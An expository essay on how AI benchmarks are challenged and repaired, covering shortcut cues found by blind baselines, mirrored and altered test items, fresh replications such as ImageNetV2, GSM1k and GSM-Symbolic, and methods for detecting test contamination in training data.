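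Stronger blind classifiers find more clues. One based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reached 72% on SNLI, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). The same classifier scored 88% when GPT-4 rather than crowd workers had written the hypotheses. Anyone who repairs a test by having a language model write the items should probably rerun the blind baseline.

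### Mirrored arguments

Niven and Kao's case is more damaging to the system that passed. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a claim, such as "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and a reason for it, such as "People can choose not to use Google". The system must choose which of two background assumptions, or "warrants", lets the reason support the claim. In this example, the correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

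*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) says that nobody can solve the test by looking only at its words or phrases. Part of the evidence was that the test makers' own neural networks learned nothing when trained on a doubled set in which each argument also appeared in reverse. The makers took this failure as a sign that the task was difficult. They did not also reverse the test items, which would have exposed the shortcut.

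Two years later BERT reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average untrained person. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were suspicious because BERT had been given none of the world knowledge that the task seems to need. They found that the word "not" appears more often in correct warrants. In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contains "not", and choosing that warrant is right 61% of the time. When they gave BERT the two warrants without the claim or the reason, it still got 71% in its best run.

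They then added a mirrored copy of every item. In one copy, the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the reason stays the same, and the other warrant is now correct. Each warrant is therefore right once and wrong once, so its words alone can't show whether it is correct. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the mirrored set, with a best run of 53%.

An average of 50% is strong evidence that the system followed very few of the arguments, if any. A system that looks only at the warrants will choose the same one in both versions, so it gets exactly one of each pair right and scores 50%. If it also followed the argument in one pair out of ten, and got both of those versions right, it would score 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55%.

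Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". The evidence supports this conclusion for BERT after this training, but it doesn't show that BERT could not have learned the task from better examples. The training set had only 1,210 items, and using the clues was a good way to do well on them. The experiment invalidates this pass without settling whether a later model could understand the arguments.

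### Questions about pictures

Vision tests have a similar history. In the first version of the Visual Question Answering dataset (VQA), crowd workers wrote questions about photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was the right answer to 39% of those beginning "How many". The workers could see the photograph as they wrote, so they rarely asked about things that weren't there. A program could answer "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" without looking at the photograph and be right 87% of the time.

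Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, built a second version of the VQA dataset by pairing photographs. They showed a worker a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A program that ignores the picture gives the same answer for both photographs, so it must get at least one wrong.

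The repair was incomplete because workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the new photograph had the same answer as the old one. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) points out that guessing from the wording still helps on the second version, though less than before.

A model given only the questions, without the pictures, fell from 48.2% on the first version to 41.4% on the second. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. The drop proves, as Goyal and colleagues argued, that such models had exploited the wording of the questions. But the winner's lead over the blind model was 12 points before the revision and 13 points after it, so its limited use of the pictures had not declined. After training on the full new dataset, it recovered to 59.1%, with a lead of 16 points. Later systems did much better, and Google's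 PaLI reached about 84% on the second version in 2022.

Ten years on, blind baselines still show that models can score well on some vision tests without seeing the images. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70–80% of their normal scores on average, and often described in detail images they had not been given. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

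One of the six benchmarks, MMMU-Pro, had already been revised to remove questions that text-only models could answer, but newer models could answer many of the remaining questions without the pictures. A test that one generation of models can't pass without the pictures may therefore be passable by the next. Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the picture was missing and asked it to guess than when they left it out without saying so. Test makers who only ask a model to guess will therefore miss some of the questions it can answer without the picture.

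Other groups also report that models can answer many questions without the images. In *MMGist* (2026), text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. But benchmark makers can avoid this problem. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces a benchmark on which six open models score only 1–9% without the images. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) runs every model on a Polish benchmark with the image removed and again with the question removed.

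If a model keeps three quarters of its score without the pictures, can it see? Asadi and colleagues tried to find out by discarding every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its picture. They then scored the same three models, with pictures, on the questions that were left:

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
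| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The MMMU-Pro scores are good evidence that the models use the images, since they scored about 70% on questions that none of them had answered correctly without the images. The microscopy scores look very poor, and GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter helps explain this, because a model that ignores the picture tends to repeat the answer it gave without it, and the filter kept only questions on which that answer was wrong. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against reading these scores as absolute measures.

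The filter also discards good questions. If three systems guess independently among five options, at least one of them will get about 49% of the questions right (1 − 0.8³), even if every question needs its picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) makes this calculation for a similar filter with five models. That filter flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, when pure guessing would have flagged 70%. It also flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions, which is more informative because a lucky guess is unlikely there. A critic who says that three quarters of a test "didn't need the images" should therefore first correct for the share that guessing alone would flag.

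### Puzzles without the puzzle

RAVEN is a 2019 set of computer-generated puzzles in a format that psychologists use to measure reasoning in people. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last cell empty and picks one of eight candidates to fill it. The rules that determine the answer are in the grid, so the candidates alone should not reveal it.

But the program that generated the puzzles made each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large grey triangle, the wrong ones will include a small grey triangle, a large black triangle and a large grey square. Most of the eight candidates are large, most are grey and most are triangles, so a system can find the answer by taking the most common value of each attribute. Hu and colleagues, who published a fix in 2021, found that a network given only the candidates did far better than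 the 12.5% expected from guessing.

I-RAVEN keeps RAVEN's grids but changes how the candidate answers are made. A program copies the right answer and changes one attribute in the copy. It then copies both candidates and changes a second attribute in the copies. A third round, with another attribute, brings the total to eight. For each of the three attributes, half of the candidates have the right value and half have the same wrong one, so counting values produces a tie. CoPINet, one of the best networks at the time, scored about 91% on RAVEN but about 46% on I-RAVEN.

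A network called the Scattering Compositional Learner soon reached about 95% on I-RAVEN. This makes the repair easier to defend against the charge that it was just a way to make machines fail. But the network was trained on thousands of puzzles from the same generator, so its score is weak evidence that it can reason about puzzles from elsewhere.

### The Winograd schemas

Levesque's Winograd schemas were designed from the beginning to resist shortcuts. In 2012 he, Davis and Leora Morgenstern gave two reasons to expect that statistical tricks would fail on them.

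The first protection was the pairing of sentences. Any clue that doesn't involve the word that differs between the two sentences points to the same noun in both, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. A program that always chose the nearest noun, for example, would score exactly 50%. Niven and Kao later added the same protection to the argument test.

Pairing sentences can't stop the changed word from giving away the answer, so "The Winograd Schema Challenge" also restricts word choice. It excludes "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. It suggests using Google searches to check for such associations.

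This check turned out to be too weak. Kocijan and colleagues give the example of Joe, who has sold his house, bought a new one and will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. In 2021 Google reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house", so search counts alone pointed to the right answer. Most of the schemas could not be solved with the statistics available in 2012, but search counts ignore context, whereas a language model learns which words are likely given everything that came before.

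The system that scored 90.1% had trained on similar problems, but the survey by Kocijan and colleagues also lists GPT-3, which scored 88.3% in 2020 without such training, so practice alone doesn't explain the defeat. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the best-known critique of the Winograd results, by Elazar and colleagues, dealt with trained systems and did not cover cases like this. GPT-3 may have seen some of the schemas on the web, but that is a separate objection that needs its own evidence.

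Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to repair the test in 2019 with WinoGrande. Davis could write only about three schemas an hour, so they turned to crowd workers, who produced about 44,000 sentences. They then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the collection and discarded sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers resolved correctly, which left 12,282. Their best model got 79.1% on the new test, while people got 94%. *WinoGrande* (2019) also reports the 90.1% score on the old schemas, which RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, reached after training on the new sentences.

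The filter also did some damage, because it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining sentences had no twin. Those sentences had lost the protection that pairing gave them. Gururangan and colleagues had warned of a similar problem a year earlier. If you delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction, which gives the test a new shortcut.

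Some of the surviving sentences were also bad. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the system has to pick which man had terrible nerves. Word association is enough to get the answer. Another says that square tablecloths would not cover round tables because the blank "were square". A third, about a duel, is hard for anyone to follow. A filter that keeps whatever simple classifiers get wrong will keep some sentences that make no sense.

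By 2021 a system called UNICORN had scored 91.2% on WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that it did so "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 later scored 87.5% when given only a few examples.

Their case against the original inference is strong. They had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to as well, and they say plainly that this was a mistake. Craig Boutilier had warned them in 2012, when he asked whether they would really be convinced that a system was intelligent if it passed. Eduard Hovy had predicted that a smart graduate student could crack the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system.

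Their verdict on UNICORN has less support. They quote flawed WinoGrande sentences, but they don't say how many of the 1,767 test sentences have such flaws or whether UNICORN's score depends on them. Most of their evidence that machines lacked common sense comes from other results, such as GPT-3's mistakes on other problems and systems that chose the right noun but the wrong explanation. That was reasonable evidence about the systems of 2022, but anyone who wants to say the same of a later system has to test that system.

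They also doubt that any collection of short questions of one type could test common sense adequately, and they suggest longer tasks with free-form answers. They openly say that this changes the kind of evidence they would accept. They also acknowledge a drawback, saying that if they had required explanations from the start, they would probably now be writing about how hard explanations are to grade.

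### Asking for the rule

A system may not use a shortcut that is available to it, and it can reach a right answer partly through a shortcut and partly through the ability being tested. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tried to find out which route models take by asking them.

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles that are simpler relatives of Chollet's ARC. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Models usually get the grids as tables of digits, where each digit stands for a colour. The researchers had the models write down the rule as well as the final grid. They then sorted the rules by whether they used the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or were wrong.

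In one puzzle, the solver must delete the top and bottom shapes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that represents each shape's colour, and deleting the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary and the rule fails on the new grid.

OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for 75.6% of the puzzles, and people did so for 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can substantially overestimate the ability being tested.

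The gap may be smaller than those percentages suggest. If 73% of o3's right answers came with the intended rule, then it solved about 55% of all the puzzles in the intended way. For people, the rules behind a further 19% or so of right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Depending on what those people had in mind, people solved between 54% and 68% of the puzzles in the intended way, so o3 might be anywhere from level with people to 13 points behind.

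The stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, which is reassuring, but two different rules can produce the same grid. Sorting the rules also took human judgment, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of the rules in a sample.

The digits were one source of unintended rules, so an obvious alteration is to show the models pictures of the grids instead. When Beger and colleagues did this, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could also run Python code. These scores alone don't show that o3 had relied on the digits, because the pictures also tested its vision. With code available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the picture puzzles, more than it solved. It often understood the rule but failed to draw the grid, and models frequently misjudged even the grid's size.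 An altered item is only useful if the rest of the task stays equally hard, which is one reason to try altered items on people too.

### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Some test makers keep only the questions that models get wrong, without looking for a shortcut. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from early 2025, is an example. Its makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) reports launch scores from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8% for OpenAI's o1, and comments that "the low scores were the point." Later models have scored far higher.

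Models score low on a test built from one model's mistakes partly because of how the questions were chosen. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 40 of their mistakes are on the same questions. If a test maker builds a new test from the 100 questions A failed, A will score 0% and B will score 60%, though the two are equally good. These lower scores don't show that either model's original 90% was undeserved.

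Results on Adversarial NLI, a successor to SNLI, can be confusing. People wrote its items in rounds, trying each time to fool a current model. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that in the second and third rounds, RoBERTa scored about 43% when trained on this data, and a version given only the hypotheses scored about 42%. On SNLI, such a small gap would have pointed to a serious flaw in the test. Here it mostly means that the full model was failing too. The same RoBERTa scored about 86% on MultiNLI, so bad training data was not the reason.

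Samuel Bowman, who led the creation of SNLI, and George Dahl argued in 2021 that collecting items that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. Such a collection can leave out skills that models already have, even if those skills are central to the ability being tested. For example, a driving test made up only of manoeuvres that last year's candidates failed might not cover basic steering.

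Humanity's First Exam, which Google released in November 2026, tests models on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026, *Humanity's First Exam*) started with questions that some model had got wrong, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and chose ones that were simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to fail. Even after this selection, the top five of 18 models got 96–98% right on a single try. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the top five averaged 85.8%.

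Most of that drop could come from occasional slips. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent tries will get all four right 89% of the time. Consistency matters a lot to anyone who relies on these models, but requiring it raises the passing mark and doesn't show that the models can't count mugs.

Google is also offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). With that much money available, people will surely find some. To interpret these tasks, it would also help to know how many questions contestants discarded because every model got them right.

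## New test items made by the old recipe

A critic who suspects that a system is too well adapted to a test's old questions can write new ones in the same way and run the test again. Unlike altering questions to remove a shortcut, this doesn't require guessing what the shortcut is. If the original score reflects an ability, the system should score about as well on the new questions, just as a driver who passed on one route should pass on another in the same town.

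If the score falls, one possible reason is overfitting, which means that the system has adapted to the particular items in the test. This can happen because the items leaked into its training data, or because researchers tried hundreds of versions of the system on the same test and kept the best. But the new items may also be harder, without anyone having noticed. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop into three parts, which amount to

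old score − new score = overfitting + change in difficulty + luck.

The definitions of these parts assume an endless supply of items from each recipe. Overfitting is the old score minus the score the system would get on endless items from the old recipe. The change in difficulty is the system's score on endless items from the old recipe minus its score on endless items from the new one. Luck is the rest, and it tends to shrink as the number of new items grows. A score on 10,000 items is usually within one point of the score on endless items, but a score near 50% on 100 items can easily be ten points off. Separating overfitting from the change in difficulty is much harder, because the experiment measures only their sum.

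A model can also keep its score on new items for a bad reason, because items made by the old recipe have the same faults. If the same sort of writers had produced more items for the argument test that BERT did well on, the word "not" would probably have kept giving answers away. If the recipe produces wrong labels, the new items will have them too. New items made this way can therefore reveal overfitting but do little to expose shortcuts.

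### A second ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning their models on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years, and many people suspected overfitting. Recht and colleagues returned to ImageNet's source, the photo-sharing site Flickr, and collected new photographs from about the same period as the originals. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, showed them 48 photographs at a time, and asked them to select those that contained a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency.

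The workers also saw some photographs from the old test, so Recht and colleagues knew how often they selected those. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers chose ten new photographs with about the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones.

Every model did worse on the new test, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, the network that made ImageNet famous in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking hardly changed. The best model on the old test came third on the new one, the fourth-best came first, and AlexNet was 64th on both.

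The size of the drops also counts against overfitting. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, we would expect the newest models to lose the most, since they came out of the most tuning. In fact the better models lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues found that the scores roughly follow the line

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2,

so a model with 70% on the old test gets about 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% gets about 68.6%. Ten points of progress on the old photographs were worth eleven on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore blamed harder photographs, though they admit that they can't rule out a kind of overfitting that costs every model the same.

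They got a similar result with CIFAR-10, a test with much smaller pictures, where the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier account of that experiment, describes a check on whether the new pictures were different in kind. The researchers added half of them to a model's training data and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy rose only from 84.9% to 85.1% in one attempt and to 85.4% in another. I don't find this very reassuring, because a thousand extra pictures among tens of thousands won't change a model much, and pictures can be harder without being different in kind.

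I think the more informative result came when Recht and colleagues changed the rule for selecting ImageNet photographs. When they took the ten photographs in each class that workers had selected most often, the models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original test. When they took photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, the models scored 3.2 points lower. With the matched photographs, they scored 11.8 points lower. All three sets came from the same pool, and the researchers had removed incorrect images from each. Someone could have chosen a rule to produce a large drop or none at all, so whoever makes new items should settle the selection rule before running any model on them.

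### How noisy votes make a test harder

Recht and colleagues had tried to make the new photographs as easy to recognise as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that this attempt had failed. In the original experiment, workers had selected the old photographs 71% of the time and the new ones 73%. Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to new workers, 40 per photograph, who selected the old ones 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Better screening of workers may explain why both rates rose, but the old photographs now had the higher rate.

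The cause was luck in the voting. Suppose each worker has a 90% chance of selecting a clear photograph and a 60% chance of selecting a murky one. The old test contains only clear photographs because its makers threw out the rest. The pool of new candidates has 200 clear photographs and 800 murky ones. To match an old photograph that nine out of ten workers selected, the tester looks for candidates that nine out of ten workers also selected.

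A clear candidate gets exactly nine votes with probability 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 0.387, so about 77 clear ones qualify. A murky candidate does so with probability 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4, or 0.040, so about 32 murky ones qualify. About 29% of the matches are therefore murky, even though they got the same number of votes as the clear photograph they are supposed to match. If a model gets 90% of clear photographs right and 50% of murky ones, it will score 90% on the old photographs and about 78% on their matches, a 12-point drop that involves no overfitting.

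More votes would solve the problem. If the tester asked 40 workers and looked for candidates with 36 votes, about 41 clear candidates and almost certainly no murky ones would qualify.

The real data matched what this explanation predicts. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per photograph instead of ten, the models' drop grew from 12 points to 14. After they corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 (±1.5) of the original 11.7 points remained. Two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points. The remaining drop could be due to overfitting or some other difference between the photographs. Either way, a careful team with no apparent wish to make the models score worse had made a test much harder than the one it was copying.

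### A fresh arithmetic test

The team behind GSM1k did more to show that its items were as hard as the originals. GSM1k is modeled on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and Scale AI commissioned it because the company suspected that GSM8K's problems had leaked into training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe how human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed about as many steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. It also dropped some problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 problems.

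The size of an answer is known exactly, so matching on it doesn't cause the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found. The number of steps was only a rough estimate of difficulty, but Zhang and colleagues also checked difficulty directly. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. In another check, people tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones, and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.

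The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of the models from the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, scored about as well on both tests. Some Claude models did better on GSM1k, which fits the finding that it was slightly easier for people.

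Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that a strong enough model learns to do elementary arithmetic problems in general, even if it has also seen some of the test. The leading developers could also have avoided overfitting by keeping GSM8K out of their training data. But the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that Mistral protected only that model from leaks.

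The weaker models hadn't merely memorised answers either. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, which is over 25 times its size. A drop also doesn't prove that test items leaked. Developers may have collected training problems that resemble the benchmark, or picked the version of a model that did best on it. Direct evidence of a leak must come from the training data or from the model's memory of the items.

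### The same questions with new numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* came out later in 2024, became much better known, and had a much bolder conclusion. A team at Apple and Washington State University turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template in 50 ways to make 50 new tests of 100 questions each.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) reported in *GSM-Symbolic* that most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma2-9B-it fell from 87% on the originals to an average of 79.1%, and Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%, but GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. When the researchers lengthened the questions by adding conditions, most models did much worse, though o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 94.0% with two added conditions and 92.7% with none. From the overall pattern, the researchers hypothesised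 that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

Part of their evidence was that a model's score varied across the 50 tests, although the questions needed the same reasoning every time. For example, Llama3-8B-instruct scored from about 69% to 81%. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that we should expect about this much variation by chance. If a model has probability p of solving each of N questions, the variance of the number it solves is Np(1 − p). With 100 questions and p = 0.74, the standard deviation is about 4.4, so most scores should fall between 65% and 83%. A model, like a person, can reason the same way each time and still make arithmetic mistakes.

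Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average had dropped by comparing the 50 new scores with the original score, which they treated as exact. But a score of 87% on 100 questions could easily be six points too high or too low. In a later version of their paper, they accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, though they defend their own.

Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new questions used larger numbers, which make arithmetic slips more likely. In the example template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed, the total is 62 toys in the original question but between 100 and 500 in the new versions. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that this change alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all the sums right on that question from 86.6% to 82.1%. The model's overall drop was 5.9 points, so larger numbers might explain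 much of it, but this extrapolates from one template.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez later examined the complete set in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026). They reran 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others, and found a significant change in only eight. The numbers in the new questions were indeed larger overall, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

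That is still more than chance would easily produce, since the usual 5% threshold would give about one false alarm in 20 models. A drop that isn't statistically significant may also be real but too small to detect with 100 templates. For two of the models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that the models were repeating patterns from their training data. So the original experiment probably did find overfitting in some models, but it was much weaker evidence about language models in general. The 2026 study covers only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

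### Smaller kiwis

The most widely quoted result in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding an irrelevant remark to each question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such remarks, GPT-4o's average score fell from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

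The added remarks make these questions depart from the old recipe, because GSM8K's problems mostly give only the information needed to solve them. A drop in scores on these questions is therefore weak evidence of whether the original scores were inflated. It may still reveal a weakness if the remarks are really irrelevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests that condition. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant remarks, so the post's author had Claude Opus 4.6 write new remarks and GPT-5.5 judge whether each one could reasonably affect the answer. One rejected remark said that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which might change the total. Only 117 of 945 questions passed this filter. The scores of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell sharply on the unfiltered questions, but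 by at most two points on the filtered ones, a drop that chance could explain.

This is good evidence that current models can ignore plainly irrelevant remarks. It is weaker evidence about Apple's questions, which may have been cleaner than the unfiltered ones in the post. Filtering with a language model is also slightly circular, because it may throw out the remarks that confuse language models. This worry is smaller because the drop also disappeared when a second model did the filtering and kept 36% of the questions, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. Nobody in either experiment gave the questions to people, though I doubt that many people would subtract the small kiwis.

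Results in English may not carry over to other languages. MGSM-Pro, which applies the template method in nine languages, found that changing the digits caused large drops in scores in many of the languages with little training data.

### Questions that did not exist before

A tester can also wait for new events and use them as test items, which nobody can leak beforehand. WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasting, by default scores models on the most recent year of weather records. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a team could fit its model to one year's data, but that this would become evident in later years.

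Examinations with new questions every year, such as mathematics olympiads, give a similar guarantee for any model whose training ended before the contest, but they don't guarantee equal difficulty. Suppose a model scores 90% on last year's exam, which was already online when the model was trained, and 75% on this year's. If the average human score also fell, from 60% to 50%, the new exam was probably harder, and there may be no overfitting. If the human average stayed at 60%, overfitting is a better explanation. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a report gives only the model's two scores.

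It helps to test all weather forecasting systems on the same year. GraphCast, a neural network, has beaten an established physics-based system on several of WeatherBench's measures. An unusually stormy year might make both score worse without changing which is better.

### Level and order

A test can thus give the wrong level of ability and still rank systems correctly. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, calls such a test "a bad thermometer and a good compass", with ImageNet as the main example. A correct ranking is enough for researchers who want to know whether a new method improves on an old one, but people who want to know whether a system is good enough for some purpose need a certificate, which requires the level to be right.

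The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt holds that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and have driven progress anyway.

Freiesleben and Zezulka report that in experiments Hardt co-authored, scores fell sharply on two alternatives to ImageNet, called LAIONet and ImageNot, but the ranking of models stayed stable. For ImageNot, Hardt and a co-author trained six well-known methods on the new pictures and found that each gave about the same improvement as it had on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores can support claims about which model is better, but not about how often a model will be right on pictures in general.

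The ranking is reliable only if the systems have prepared in similar ways. The ImageNet models had mostly learned from the same training pictures, and all lost about the same amount of accuracy. Language models differ much more in their training. Koyejo cites work by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt on what happens when some developers train their models for the kind of task in a test and others don't. Such training isn't cheating, but it distorts the ranking. The drops on GSM1k could also change the ranking. If one model scores 80% on the old problems and loses 8 points on new ones, while another scores 76% and loses nothing, the second model is better.

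Passing a test usually means reaching a certain score, such as a fixed mark or the human average. Inflated scores are therefore a relevant fault, even if the test ranks models perfectly, and critics are right to point them out. But enthusiasts can still use the ranking to argue that models have improved. The two sides often misunderstand each other because a headline such as "new model scores 90%" can mean either that the model reached a certain level or that it did better than earlier models.

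### What a drop justifies

When scores fall on fresh items of equal difficulty, the critic may replace the old score with the new one. Suppose a model scores 85% on a public test, its developer announces that it has reached the pass mark of 80%, and it then scores 77% on a fresh copy that people find equally hard. If the copy is large enough to rule out luck, the developer should withdraw the announcement. If the fresh items turn out to be harder, the critic must first subtract the part of the drop caused by the extra difficulty, which for ImageNet was about two thirds.

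The critic can't conclude that the model lacks the ability. It still solved 77% of problems it had never seen, and overfitting to the old problems can't explain those answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. By that definition, a right answer to a new problem is evidence for reasoning, although a familiar problem with new numbers is only slightly novel. A critic who thinks the model solved the new problems by a shortcut has to alter the items instead.

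It is reasonable to deny the ability when a model scores close to chance on the new items, as BERT did on the mirrored arguments. GSM1k's answers are whole numbers and the questions are not multiple choice, so guessing would score close to zero. Even the most overfitted models that Zhang and colleagues tested could still solve new problems.

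## Evidence that the test was in the training data

When a model does worse on new questions, people usually suspect that the old ones were in its training data. Researchers can check by searching that data, if the developer has published it, or by testing what the model has memorized. Their findings may support three different claims, which people often confuse.

Exposure, also called contamination, means only that test items were in the training data. Memorization means that the model can reproduce something from those items, such as their wording or answers. Score inflation means that the model scores higher than it would have without the exposure. Exposure doesn't always inflate scores. A student who glances at an exam paper beforehand may forget it, or may remember a question perfectly but have been able to answer it anyway.

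If exposure helps a model only on the exposed items, then

inflation = share of items exposed × (score on those items − score on them without exposure).

Suppose 10% of the items leaked, and the model gets 95% of those right but would have got 75% without the leak. Its overall score is then inflated by 0.10 × 20, or 2 points. A search can estimate the share of items that leaked, and anyone who can run the model can measure its score on them. The score it would have got on them without the leak is much harder to determine.

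### Overlapping text

The simplest search looks for runs of identical text. A developer might count an item as contaminated if any 13-gram in it, meaning a run of 13 words or word pieces ("tokens"), also appears in the training data. The rules vary a lot. OpenAI used runs of 8 to 13 tokens for GPT-3, but for GPT-4 it checked three random 50-character strings from each item.

Stock phrases cause false alarms in searches for text that a test shares with the training data. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two algebra questions about different theorems that share a long run of text only because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on. A reading test built from Wikipedia articles will also overlap with any training data that includes Wikipedia, even if none of its questions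 leaked.

Measures of overlap between a test and the training data miss contaminated items when the wording has changed slightly or the settings are strict. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compared four such measures on 13 benchmarks and 7 models. When the measures required matching runs longer than 8 tokens, or ignored strings that appear only once in the training data, they missed many items that seemed to have helped the models. Singh and colleagues concluded that several developers had probably underestimated the effect of contamination for this reason.

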